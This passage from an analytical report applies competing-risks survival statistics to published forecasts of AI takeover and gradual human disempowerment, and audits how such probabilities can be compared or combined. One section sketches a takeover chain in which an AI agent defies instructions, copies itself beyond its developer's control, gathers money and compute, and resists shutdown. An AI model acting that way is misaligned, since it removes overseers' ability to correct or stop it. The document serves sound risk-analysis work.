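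This is the Aalen–Johansen estimator, which dates from 1978. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* (Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2004) applies it to 305 women treated for breast cancer. The first death from the disease came when 304 women were at risk, and the next when 302 were. Because nearly all the women were still alive, each death adds about 0.3% to the cumulative incidence, bringing it to about 0.6% after two deaths.

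The S in this formula comes from the Kaplan–Meier estimator of 1958. At each event time, the estimator calculates the fraction of patients at risk who did not have an event, then multiplies these fractions together. *On the calibration of survival models with competing risks* (2026) presents the two estimators. Kaplan–Meier is suitable for S, where any type of event counts, but problems arise when researchers use it for one type of event at a time.

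An AI forecaster has only one world to observe, so they could use the Aalen–Johansen estimator only on simulated futures or historical analogies, such as states that lost their independence.

### Why the separate probabilities mislead

A forecaster who looks at only one pathway at a time will calculate net probabilities. If the two pathways are independent, which no data could confirm, each net probability depends only on that pathway's own cumulative hazard. For takeover this is 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.65, and for disempowerment it is 0.025 + 0.20 + 0.45 = 0.675. The net probabilities are then

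takeover: 1 − exp(−0.65) = 48%

disempowerment: 1 − exp(−0.675) = 49%.

If the two events are independent, the probability that humanity loses control within 30 years is 73%. Adding their separate probabilities, 48% and 49%, gives 97%, which is too high because it double-counts the futures in which both events would have happened if neither could prevent the other. Those make up 48% of 49%, or about 23% of all futures.

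Two independent net probabilities of 5% would overlap by only a quarter of a percentage point, so a forecaster could safely add them.

Two independent net probabilities can be combined correctly by multiplying the chances of escape. People escape takeover in 52% of futures and disempowerment in 51%, so they escape both in 27%, the same survival probability as before. But the net probabilities at year 30 don't include timing, so they don't show which event comes first. If both hazards were constant for all 30 years and produced the same 48% and 49%, takeover would come first in 36% of futures and disempowerment in 37%. Two forecasters could therefore agree on both net probabilities but disagree about which pathway is more likely to come first.

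This also explains the reversal in the main example. Disempowerment has a slightly higher net probability than takeover, 49% against 48%, yet takeover comes first much more often, 43% against 30%. By the time the disempowerment hazard reaches its highest level in year 15, takeover has already happened in 38% of futures. Disempowerment rarely preempts takeover, because its hazard is low in the years when takeover is most likely. Takeover's cumulative incidence is therefore only 5 points below its net probability, while disempowerment's is 19 points below.

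Two forecasters could thus use identical hazards, and one could report that disempowerment is the slightly larger risk while the other reports that takeover is clearly larger. Only the second forecaster answers the question of which is more likely to end human control in the actual world.

### The same mistake in medicine

Medical researchers have made this mistake often enough for statisticians to measure it. It comes from how they handle patients they can no longer follow. A patient in a five-year study may move abroad after two years, and her doctors then know only that she was well when she left. Statisticians call this censoring. The Kaplan–Meier method removes her from the number at risk and in effect assumes that she still faces the same risk as the patients who stayed. That is reasonable for someone who has moved abroad, but many researchers treat patients who die of something else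 the same way. The method then assumes that the dead still face the risk of the disease.

Censoring takeovers would mean treating a world that AI systems seized in year 3 as if observation had stopped that year with people still in charge. Takeovers would still reduce the number of futures at risk, but only disempowerment events would lower the Kaplan–Meier product. The product would approach exp(−0.675), and subtracting that from one gives the net probability of 49%.

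Most of the excess arises in the last 15 years. In a world without takeovers, a hazard of 0.03 would end human control in 36% of the remaining futures during that time. The censoring method applies this 36% to all futures without earlier disempowerment. These make up 80% of the total, but takeovers have already ended human control in many of them. This gives a 29% chance of disempowerment during those years. The correct figure is 16%, because people still have control in only 48% of futures when the period begins, and takeovers end it in some of these too.

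The error is easy to see in the heart failure data from Austin, Lee and Fine (2016), *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data*, because every patient's outcome over five years was known. Of 16,237 people admitted to hospitals in Ontario, 5,970 (36.8%) died of cardiovascular causes. One minus the Kaplan–Meier estimate, with other deaths censored, gives 43.0%. Austin and colleagues point out that this method overestimates the probability even when the two causes of death are independent. If they were independent, 43.0% would correctly estimate how many patients would die of cardiovascular causes in the absence of other causes of death, but the share who actually did would still be 36.8%.

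The error can also distort comparisons. *An Introduction to Competing Risks in Epidemiology*, by Sørensen, Horváth-Puhó and Peacock, compares the ten-year risk of a heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death in 156,245 Danish patients with blood clots in their veins and in a matched sample of the general population. Kaplan–Meier gave 30.7% for the patients and 23.2% for the general population, a difference of 7.5 points. Aalen–Johansen gave 23.5% and 20.2%, a difference of 3.3 points. The error was larger for the patients because more of them died of other causes first. A forecaster who compares net probabilities of disempowerment in two scenarios could exaggerate the difference if takeover is more likely in one of them.

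A meta-analysis of 55 studies, *Kaplan-Meier survival analysis overestimates cumulative incidence of health-related events* (2018), found that Kaplan–Meier estimates were 1.41 times the cumulative incidence on average, and 2.36 times where competing events were frequent. In the drug trials of Stegherr and colleagues, the average ratio was lower, about 1.2, but the overestimate was sometimes much larger in individual results. In one trial, where three of 274 patients had a certain side effect, the Aalen–Johansen estimate was 3.7% and the Kaplan–Meier estimate was 20.8%. The mistake is common in leading journals. Austin and Fine found 31 randomized trials in which competing events could have mattered, of which 24 reported a Kaplan–Meier analysis and only five reported using cumulative incidence.

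*Measuring Kaplan–Meier Overestimation Under Competing Risks* (Espuny-Pujol, 2026) gives the most detailed analysis of what determines the size of the error. In a simple example, 30 of 100 patients relapse and 40 die without relapsing. If all the deaths come first, half of the remaining 60 patients relapse, so Kaplan–Meier puts the risk of relapse at 50% instead of 30%. If all the relapses come first, it correctly gives 30% for relapse, but it puts the risk of death at 57% instead of 40%, because 40 of the remaining 70 patients die. Espuny-Pujol proves that whenever at least two types of event occur, the separate Kaplan–Meier risks add up to more than the true total by the end of the study.

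The largest error among the six real datasets in the paper concerns 241 people with a blood condition called MGUS, which can turn into cancer. After 25 years, 58 had developed the cancer (24.1%), 145 had died without it (60.2%), and 38 had done neither. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the cancer risk was 38.6%. Together, the Kaplan–Meier estimates for cancer and for death without it came to 113%, which is 28.7 points above the true total of 84%. A sum above 100% is obviously wrong, but the 97% in the AI example is more dangerous because it could pass for a pessimistic forecast.

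To describe the order of events, Espuny-Pujol pairs every event of interest with every competing event and calculates the share of pairs in which the competing event came first. In simulations, this share largely explained how the total error was divided between the two events, and a rule based on it also predicted the errors in the six datasets well. In the AI example, the takeover comes before the disempowerment in about 81% of pairs. The rule therefore assigns 77% of the total error to the disempowerment figure, close to the actual share of just under 80%.

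Forecasters can also check the total first, as the paper suggests. The error in one event's probability can't exceed the error in the total, so if the separate probabilities add up to only slightly more than the true total, each must be close to correct.

### How the horizon changes the answer

With the same invented inputs, the results at three horizons are:

| Horizon | Takeover first | Disempowerment first | Neither | Net probability of takeover | Net probability of disempowerment |
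|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | 26% | 2% | 72% | 26% | 2% |
| Year 15 | 38% | 14% | 48% | 39% | 20% |
| Year 30 | 43% | 30% | 27% | 48% | 49% |

The choice between the two kinds of probability hardly matters at year 5. Stegherr and colleagues likewise found smaller errors when they evaluated the drug trials at earlier dates. By year 30 the choice determines which pathway ranks first, because the net probabilities cross after 28 years and nine months, when the two cumulative hazards become equal.

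Takeover is more likely than disempowerment to come first at all three horizons, but the odds fall from 12:1 at year 5 to 1.4:1 at year 30. If the hazards of the last period continued indefinitely, disempowerment would become the more likely first event after about year 102. By then, people would still have control in fewer than 2% of futures, so the early years largely determine the ranking.

The starting date has a larger effect. Suppose five years pass without a loss of control and the forecaster keeps the same hazards for the remaining 25 years. Disempowerment then comes first in 39% of futures and takeover in 24%. The ranking has reversed because the years with the highest takeover hazard are over.

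This makes it hard to compare forecasts with different time frames. Christiano's warning in November 2026 concerned the next three years, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that could take decades. Someone who expects takeover to be the main danger until 2030 and someone who expects disempowerment to be the main danger between 2030 and 2055 may be assuming the same hazards. To find out, they would have to state probabilities for the same start date and horizon.

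## What published forecasts measure and whether they can be added

Few published forecasts about AI share a start date and a horizon, and many of them describe different events. Before comparing or adding two numbers, a forecaster can ask five questions about each:

1. Which event does the number describe?
2. By when would the event have to happen?
3. What condition did the author attach to it?
4. Can the event overlap with the others in the comparison, or does each future count only once?
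5. Is it the probability that the event happens first, or that it would happen if no competing event could prevent it?

The fifth question is whether a forecast is a cumulative incidence or a net probability. Authors seldom say which they mean, and many have probably never considered the difference, so the forecaster usually has to infer it from the wording.

### How one forecaster's numbers overlap

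In 2023 Christiano published several probabilities, including 22% for an AI takeover, 20% for most humans dying within ten years of the first powerful AI (AI good enough to make human labor obsolete), and 46% for humanity irreversibly damaging its future in some way within the same ten years. Their sum, 88%, is not the probability of any outcome, because some futures are counted in more than one of the three, as his own breakdown shows.

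| Kind of future | Takeover | Most humans die | Future irreversibly damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover, and most humans die within ten years | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Takeover, and most humans are still alive after ten years | 11% | | 11% |
| Most humans die without a takeover, for example in a war | | 9% | 9% |
| Damage of some other kind | | | 15% |
| Total | 22% | 20% | 46% |

Of the 20 percentage points assigned to mass death, 11 also involve takeover, so the probability of a takeover or mass death is 22 + 20 − 11 = 31%. The other 15 points bring the total to 46%. The four rows don't overlap, so a forecaster can add them.

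Christiano's probabilities don't show which outcome comes first. He started with a 22% chance of AI takeover and then added only the futures that takeover had not already covered. If people created a permanent dictatorship in the third year and AI systems overthrew it in the eighth, that future would probably belong to the 22%, although the dictatorship came first. The 15% for other damage is also hard to classify, because his examples (humanity driving itself crazy, creating a permanent dystopia and making unwise commitments) could include gradual disempowerment, power seizure by people and outcomes that are neither.

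The ten-year horizon is also unusual because it starts when someone builds powerful AI. To convert the 22% into a probability by 2040, a forecaster would need Christiano's probabilities for when that happens. He also asked readers not to take the exact numbers seriously, saying that they had half a significant figure and that he might answer 33% one day and 66% another.

### Different events under similar names

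Surveys have covered AI takeover for more than fifty years. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, recount a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that Donald Michie, an early AI researcher, described in 1973. Of those who answered a question about an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines, about half called the risk negligible and most of the others called it substantial. Michie's brief account gives no definition of takeover and no date, so nobody can tell whether opinion has changed since.

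Even a precise definition may describe something other than loss of control. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the ninth wave of a regular survey of AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting contests. The survey, conducted in May and June 2026, defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050. The same experts give a 62% chance of a much smaller event by 2050, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

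Neither threshold identifies a permanent loss of control. Humanity could recover from such a catastrophe. A bloodless takeover would not count as one, and gradual disempowerment would count only if many people later died.

The choice of event and horizon can also hide how much two groups agree. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2023) reports forecasts from 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters. After eight weeks of reading and argument, the worried group's median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the skeptics' was 0.12%. When the question covered extinction, major population declines and very low well-being over the next thousand years, the medians were 40% and 30%.

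The worried group placed most of its probability before 2100, while the skeptics spread theirs more evenly over the thousand years. But the wider question changed both the event and the time horizon, so the two medians can't show how much each change contributed to the convergence. One critic also objected that a typical takeover might not meet the narrower definition, since the economy could be growing very fast and whoever was in power might keep some humans alive.

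Some definitions depend on the forecaster's values. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of Kulveit et al., puts the probability of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%. In an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he defined doom as a state in which he could see that almost everything he values had been destroyed and that whatever forces ran civilization would not produce anything he was likely to value. People might not literally be dead, but they might survive only as poor digital copies that nobody ever runs.

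Wiblin then asked what the probability of doom would be for someone who thought a future full of busy, competing machine intelligences was good. Duvenaud said probably 5–10%. He expects competition to win out in either case, and his number changed because that outcome would no longer count as doom. Whether a takeover has happened doesn't depend on whether anyone likes the result, so his 70–80% can't be compared directly with Christiano's 22% for takeover.

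In a survey from February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of people who lead work on existential risk, estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Since the question didn't specify a cause, the answers should cover every pathway, including a nuclear war without AI. They are therefore roughly estimates of one minus the survival probability at 2100, if all respondents understood disempowerment the same way.

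Respondents did not all count the same outcomes. One excluded any future in which considered human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they are today had disappeared. Another excluded a deliberate handover to a successor species that kept many human values. A third wondered how much control most people have over their time even now. This report's definitions include a handover that people could not reverse, so some of these answers are too low for its purposes. The respondents were also far from a random sample, because the organizers invited people who already worked on these risks.

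The wording of a question can affect forecasts even when one event is part of another. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Some gave the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Others gave the probability that human inability to control AI would cause such an outcome. The second event is part of the first, so it can't be more likely. Yet 51% of those asked the narrower question gave a probability above 10%, compared with 47% for the broader one. The gap may be due to chance, since different people answered the two questions, but subtracting one result from the other would give a negative probability for all the disasters that don't involve a failure of control.

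### Why figures with different conditions don't make a curve

In November 2026 Christiano told Patel that takeover within a year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Wells reported that Christiano, in his Toronto lectures the same month, called a takeover within three years "something like a coin flip" if AI development continued as fast as possible.

If the two numbers are treated as points on a single hazard curve, the hazard would appear to almost triple after November 2027. A 10% probability in the first year corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.105, because exp(−0.105) = 0.90, and a 50% probability over three years corresponds to 0.693. The remaining 0.588 would fall in the second and third years, at an average of 0.294 per year.

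However, Christiano's 10% allows for some chance that developers or governments slow down, while his coin flip assumes they don't. He told Patel that at full speed the risk over the next year would be significantly more than 10%. If he meant 20% (an invented figure), the cumulative hazard would be 0.223 in the first year and 0.470 over the next two, or 0.235 per year. The hazard would then be almost flat, and the apparent tripling would come from combining a forecast that allows for a slowdown with one that doesn't.

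A three-year figure without the condition would need two more inputs:

P(takeover) = P(full speed) × P(takeover at full speed) + P(slower) × P(takeover if slower).

If AI development has a 60% chance of continuing at full speed, and the risk is 50% if it does and 20% if it doesn't, the overall risk is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 38%. The 60% and 20% are invented figures; Christiano has given neither. He hopes governments will slow development sharply, but says that even then the risk "remains exceptionally high".

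The mixture also changes over time. In this example, full-speed futures make up 60% of the total at the start but only 48% of those in which people still have control after three years, because a larger share of them have ended in takeover. The average hazard therefore falls from 0.17 to 0.15 per year, even if the hazard within each group is constant. Someone who saw only the average hazard might conclude that the world was getting safer, although the hazard had not fallen in any individual future.

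Christiano's older figures have the same problem. In his 2023 estimate of 22%, he allowed for realistic efforts to prevent a takeover. Of that, 15 points were for takeover by AI systems that humans had built, and seven were for takeover by systems that AI had built. When a reader asked about a world without any effort at prevention, he raised the 15% to about 50%, but added that it was hard to say what "no effort" meant. Comparing this 50% with his coin flip of 2026 can't show how much more worried he has become, because the 50% is conditional on no precautions, while the coin flip is conditional on speed and has a three-year horizon.

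Conditions matter especially for forecasts of people seizing power. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (Torges, 2026) estimates a probability of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve the alignment problem in time, so that AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them intend. If alignment is solved, AI systems would rarely seize control for goals of their own. The 23% therefore applies mainly to futures where Christiano's kind of takeover does not happen, and adding it to the 50% estimate would give 73%, which is not the probability of any particular outcome.

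An unconditional forecast requires multiplying the estimate by the probability that its conditions hold. If superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving this century, and alignment then has a 50% chance of being solved in time (both numbers are invented), the 23% becomes about 9% (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.23).

Torges also sets aside futures in which power concentrates without a deliberate seizure, and cites gradual disempowerment as an example. On one reading, those futures stay in the total but don't count as seizures, so the 23% is already a share of all the futures that meet the conditions. On the other, Torges imagined a world in which they could not happen, so the 23% is closer to a net probability. In that case, if gradual disempowerment came first in 30% of the futures (another invented input), only about 16% (0.7 × 23%) would end in a seizure.

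Torges reached the 23% by giving each route to power a probability range and adding the midpoints. The range for an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, for example, is 2–10%, so its midpoint is 6%. Adding the routes is reasonable, because each number is the probability that the route ends with a small group in control of the future, and one group's lasting control would normally rule out another's. Using midpoints is riskier, because if Torges considers 3% much more likely than 9%, the estimate should be below 6%, and similar errors along other routes would add up. Torges allows that the total could be a few points lower. Most of the routes also depend on a single guess, a 70% chance that one country gains a decisive advantage over the rest, so an error in that guess would shift most of the estimates in the same direction.

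The Forecasting Research Institute's catastrophe figures also depend on how fast AI progresses. If progress is rapid and AI can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert puts the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10%. If progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, the figure is 2%. An overall probability would require weights for the slow scenario, the rapid one and anything in between.

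An earlier wave of the panel asked what share of panelists would later choose "rapid" as the closest description of AI in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) now reports that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose it. The institute corrected the wording after *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* pointed out that the question did not ask how likely rapid progress was. Someone could be certain that progress would not be rapid and still expect 23% of the panel to judge otherwise. Multiplying the 10% by 0.23 would therefore use a forecast of panelists' opinions as if it were the probability of rapid progress.

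### Why medians don't add up

In the rapid scenario, the median expert forecast in the 2026 survey was 10% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 15% for a catastrophe from any cause. The first figure is 67% of the second, and the Forecasting Research Institute also reports 67% as the median share of the risk that experts attributed to AI. These two results did not have to match, because the institute calculated each expert's own share and took the median of those shares, which can differ considerably from one median divided by another.

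Dividing or subtracting two medians may not give the median of the experts' individual ratios or differences. Suppose three hypothetical experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, 10% and 12%, and the chance of any catastrophe at 2%, 40% and 15%. The medians are 10% and 15%, as in the survey, and dividing them gives AI a share of about 67%. But the experts' individual shares are 50%, 25% and 80%, with a median of 50%. Subtracting the medians gives a 5% chance of a catastrophe without AI, but the experts' individual figures are 1%, 30% and 3%, with a median of 3%.

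In the slow scenario the median share was only about 30%. The experts disagreed about what it means to attribute a catastrophe to AI. Those who gave AI a large share wrote that it was becoming so entangled with every path to catastrophe that they found it hard to imagine one without AI. Those who gave it a smaller share rejected this and considered the main non-AI dangers substantial risks in their own right. If a false alarm from an AI system helped start a nuclear war, the first group might call it an AI catastrophe and the second a nuclear war, so two experts could expect the same future and still report very different shares.

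An older survey has a similar problem with medians. In 2021, 75 researchers in AI safety and governance supposed that AI had led to an existential catastrophe and divided 100% among five scenarios and "other". The medians were between 10% and 12.5% for the five scenarios and 20% for "other", so they add up to between 70% and 82.5%, less than the 100% each researcher divided.

Medians can add up to less than 100% even when each person's answers total 100%. If three people divide 100% among three scenarios as 80/10/10, 10/80/10 and 10/10/80, the median for each scenario is 10% and the medians add up to 30%. Each person is confident in one scenario, but the medians don't reflect this because only one person gives each scenario 80%. Averages always total 100% if each person's answers do. In the survey, the averages were 15–18% for each of the five scenarios and 25% for "other".

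The survey also shows how much this problem can affect an estimate of takeover risk. Three of the scenarios involved misaligned AI gaining control of the future: the sudden takeover associated with Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and the slow and sudden dangers from Christiano's 2019 essay. The medians for these three scenarios add up to less than 38%, but when the researchers added each respondent's three probabilities first, the median of the totals was 50%.

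### What "no major disruption" leaves out

Many people use surveys about when very capable AI will arrive to estimate when a takeover could happen. Müller and Bostrom surveyed 170 people in 2012 and 2013, asking them to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Respondents' median date for a 50% chance of AI that could do most human jobs was 2040. Müller and Bostrom took this assumption from a 2011 survey that began "Assuming no global catastrophe halts progress". Grace and colleagues kept it in 2023, and their respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

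A catastrophe that stops science is a competing risk for the arrival of AI. Respondents who assume that it can't happen give a net probability, which is the probability of arrival with the competing risk removed. The actual probability that AI arrives by 2047 must be lower if there is any chance of such a catastrophe before then. For example, a 50% net probability over the 24 years from 2023 to 2047 corresponds to a constant hazard of 0.029 per year. If there is also an independent catastrophe hazard of 0.01 per year (an invented input), the probability that AI arrives by 2047, before any catastrophe, is 45%.

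The wording also excludes some of the futures that matter most here. If AI systems that were still worse than people at some tasks seized control in 2035, that would surely disrupt human science, so a respondent who followed the instruction would have to ignore that future when estimating when more capable AI would arrive. It is less clear whether a worldwide pause that governments imposed for safety would count as a "negative" disruption, and respondents may have differed on this.

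Grace and colleagues asked a second group when machines would be able to do every occupation, and left out the assumption of no major disruption. This group's date for a 50% chance was 2116, about 70 years later than the first group's. The second question also asked about occupations instead of tasks and came after several questions about individual jobs. Grace and colleagues don't know which difference caused the gap, so it isn't a reliable measure of how much disruption researchers expect.

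The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a question with a better design. Experts gave the probability that AGI would exist before 2100, and then the date it would arrive if it did. AGI meant roughly AI that outperforms excellent professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. The median probability was 80% and the median date was 2050. The other 20% includes futures in which a catastrophe prevents AGI, so experts did not have to assume that no such catastrophe would happen.

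Multiplying gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, though this is approximate because the two medians may come from different people. The overall probability reaches 50% around 2057, later than the survey's 2050, because the survey's date assumes that AGI is eventually developed. The question counts AGI as existing when more than half of the panel agrees that it does, but if AI systems had taken control first, the panel might no longer exist.

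### The audit in one table

| Forecast | Event | By when | Condition | Overlap | First or stand-alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023: 22% | Takeover | Mostly within ten years of powerful AI | None | 11 points also count as mass death; all 22 lie inside the 46% | Unclear |
| Christiano to Patel, 2026: about 10% | Takeover | November 2027 | None | No other pathway included | Unclear, but matters little over one year |
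| Christiano in Wells, 2026: about 50% | Takeover | November 2029 | Fastest possible development | No other pathway included | Unclear, but matters little over three years |
| Forecasting Research Institute: 10% | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people | 2100 | Rapid progress by 2030 | Part of the risk from any cause | Neither, since another catastrophe could come earlier |
| Torges: 23% | Control by fewer than 25 people | No date for the seizure | Superintelligence this century, alignment solved | Leaves out gradual disempowerment | Unclear |
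| Summit survey: 25% | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | None | Merges all pathways | Total for all pathways |
| 2021 survey: 10–12.5% each | Five AI scenarios | No date | An AI catastrophe happens | Scenarios may overlap | Shares of a total |
| Duvenaud: 70–80% | Loss of almost everything he values | 2100 | None | Merges all pathways | Total for all pathways |
| Rosenberg and colleagues: 20% and 0.12% | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2100 | None | Merges pathways | Total for all pathways |
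| Grace and colleagues: 50% | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 | No major disruption | Not a loss of control | Stand-alone |

No two rows from different forecasters have the same event, date and condition, so adding them requires further assumptions. The summit survey's total and Duvenaud's are the closest match, but the difference between 25% and 70–80% may come partly from what each person counts as a loss.

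### What the forecasts reveal about the order

None of these sources gives a probability for each pathway coming first by a common date. Wiblin asked Duvenaud for nearly that, a breakdown between acute and gradual disempowerment, but Duvenaud gave his definition of doom and a single total probability.

Elsewhere in the interview he did describe an order of events. In the full 80,000 Hours transcript, he says gradual disempowerment will most likely go on for a while, perhaps until machines make up much of the military, followed by a fast loss of power, such as a coup or a strange new kind of government that nobody expected. He considers people's weaker hold on the state one of the precursors of the fast event.

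Of the forecasters, Duvenaud comes closest to giving an order of arrival, but his sequence doesn't settle which pathway would count as first because he doesn't say whether the lock-in date would fall before or after the coup. People rather than AI might also carry out the coup, and he gives no probability for the sequence.

The 2021 survey had a promising design for this purpose because respondents divided one total among several scenarios. If the scenarios could not overlap and had a common deadline, the answers would have been shares of first arrivals. But the researchers acknowledged problems with overlap and set no deadline. They also found that 69% of respondents had lowered their probability of the *Superintelligence* scenario since entering the field. They suggested one possible reason was that respondents now thought other scenarios were more likely to happen first. If so, respondents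 had lowered their estimate of the cumulative incidence of sudden takeover, but their estimate of its net probability might not have changed.

Opinions about priorities are an even less direct guide. In the summit survey, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more effort put into preventing AI-enabled takeover by people, while on average respondents leaned slightly toward less effort on preventing takeover by misaligned AI. These answers don't necessarily rank the dangers, because at least one respondent chose whatever seemed most neglected.

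Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future. The median answer was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the skeptics. The question is close to asking when human control ends, but the answers don't distinguish AI seizing control from humans slowly handing it over.

Christiano gives takeover a 50% chance of happening within three years at full speed. If gradual disempowerment is very unlikely to become permanent that soon, takeover comes first in about half of those futures. Gradual disempowerment can come first in at most the other half, and only if all of those futures eventually end that way. Anyone who accepts Christiano's estimate should therefore expect takeover to be the more likely first event under full-speed development. Christiano has published no number that would support a similar conclusion for a world that slows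 down.

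## Estimating hazards for events that have never happened

The published forecasts include very few of the hazards the calculation needs, and none gives a yearly rate for gradual disempowerment. Medical statisticians estimate hazards by counting events among patients at risk, but here the count is zero because nobody has yet recorded a permanent loss of human control.

### What four quiet years can show

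A count of zero still gives a little information about the hazard. If the hazard is h per year, the chance of n years without an event is exp(−hn), which falls to 5% when hn is about 3. A hazard above 3/n would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time, so statisticians use 3/n as a 95% upper bound, a method called the rule of three. If 300 patients take a new drug and none of them dies of it, the true death rate could still be as high as one in 100.

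OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about four years ago. Four years without a failure put an upper bound on the hazard of 3/4, or 0.75 per year. At that rate, people would have a 98% chance of losing control within the next five years. The true hazard could also be close to zero, so the record is compatible with almost any forecast. Lowering the bound to 0.01 per year would take 300 years without a failure.

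Counting from an earlier year doesn't help. Starting in 1956, the year of the workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name, gives 70 years and a bound of 0.043. But the programs of 1970 could not have taken over anything, so including those years is like including the years before a patient started taking a drug when estimating the risk of its side effects.

The four years are also weak evidence for settling disagreements between forecasters. The probability of four years without an event was 79% with an annual hazard of 0.06 and 98% with a hazard of 0.005. Someone who had considered the two hazards equally likely should now put 45% on the higher one.

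The absence of past events can't show which pathway is more likely to come first, because it puts an upper bound on the sum of the two hazards, while the order depends on their ratio. For gradual disempowerment, even saying that it hasn't happened is a judgment, since the lock-in date could pass without anyone noticing. There is also a selection problem, because a takeover that killed everyone would leave nobody to count it, so anyone who checks the record will find no such takeover. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) calls this problem the "anthropic shadow".

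### What can stand in for a count

Beard and colleagues reviewed 66 sources that put numbers on threats to humanity's survival. In 45% of them, including every source on AI, the numbers rested at least partly on someone's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument.

A forecaster can sometimes do better by looking for precursors, events that have already happened and could lead to a permanent loss. If the loss requires a chain of events, its probability is the product of the probabilities of the links, each conditional on the links before it. For a takeover, the chain might start with an AI agent that acts against its instructions. The agent might then copy itself to computers outside its developer's control, acquire money and more computers, and resist every attempt to shut it down. There is some data on the early links but none on the last, and an error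 in the last link's probability changes the product by the same factor. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that influenza research would start a pandemic. Both used the same chain, a laboratory infection followed by a biosecurity failure, but they differed by a factor of more than ten million.

Structural models allow for several routes to the same failure. The simplest is a fault tree, which engineers use to trace a breakdown to the combinations of faults that could cause it. A Bayesian network can also represent faults that make each other more likely. Beard and colleagues rate Bayesian networks above fault trees for rigor and handling uncertainty, but they are harder to build because they require a probability for every conditional relationship.

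Most of those probabilities come from judgment, which varies in quality. According to Beard and colleagues, most people can learn to state their uncertainty reliably with a few hours of training, but few people who publish estimates of existential risk mention having had any. Another established method gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions with known answers. Nobody can test experts on takeovers, but testing their forecasts of nearer events is a partial substitute.

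One such test happened by accident in 2026. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, measures the length of software tasks that a model completes 80% of the time, where length is the number of hours a human expert would need. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts to forecast this figure for the end of the year. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR reported a model that reached 3.1 hours. The experts probably underestimated progress, so a forecaster who relies on such panels to date dangerous capabilities might move those dates earlier. The result is weak evidence about how well the same experts would forecast a slow political process such as lock-in.

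### Top-down and bottom-up questions

An interviewer can obtain an expert's hazards in two ways. In the top-down method, the expert gives the total probability of a permanent loss and splits it among the pathways. In the bottom-up method, the expert separately estimates each pathway's probability for each year, assuming no failure has happened before then, and the interviewer combines the answers.

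For a five-year horizon, the top-down questions could be:

1. What is the probability that by the end of 2031 people will have permanently lost control of their future, in any way?
2. If they have, what is the probability that the first permanent loss was a takeover, gradual disempowerment, a power seizure by people or another permanent catastrophe? The four answers must total 100%.
3. If they have, how likely is it that the loss came in each of the five years?

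The bottom-up questions could be:

1. Suppose people still have control on January 1, 2027. What is the probability that a takeover happens during 2027, before any other permanent loss?
2. What are the probabilities for gradual disempowerment, power seizure by people and another permanent catastrophe, on the same supposition?
3. Suppose people still have control on January 1, 2028. What are the four probabilities for 2028? (The interviewer repeats this for each year to 2031.)

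A probability P over T years corresponds to a constant hazard of

hazard = −ln(1 − P)/T,

where ln is the natural logarithm. For 10% over five years this is 0.105/5, or about 0.021 per year. Dividing 10% by five gives 0.020, which is close enough, but the shortcut fails for larger probabilities. For 50% over five years it gives 0.10, and the correct hazard is 0.139.

The table uses invented numbers to show one expert's answers to both sets of questions. The top-down total is 10% over five years, and the bottom-up probabilities are the same every year.

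| Pathway | Top-down: share of the total | Hazard per year | Bottom-up: probability per year | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 50% | 0.0105 | 2% | 0.0205 |
| Gradual disempowerment | 20% | 0.0042 | 1% | 0.0102 |
| Power seizure by people | 20% | 0.0042 | 1% | 0.0102 |
| Other permanent catastrophe | 10% | 0.0021 | 0.5% | 0.0051 |
| All pathways | 100% | 0.021 | 4.5% | 0.046 |

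If people have a 4.5% chance of losing control each year, their chance of keeping it for all five years is 0.955^5, or about 79%. The bottom-up estimate of the total risk is therefore 21%, twice what the same expert said when asked directly. Takeover makes up about half of the risk under both methods, so comparing them shows that the expert has a fairly stable view of which outcome would come first but not of the total risk.

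Experts can easily forget to suppose that people still have control when answering the later bottom-up questions. In the main example, the takeover hazard after year 15 is 0.01, but the probability of a takeover in year 16, as seen from the start, is about 0.5%, because people still have control in 48% of futures by then. An expert who answered 0.5% would understate the hazard by about half.

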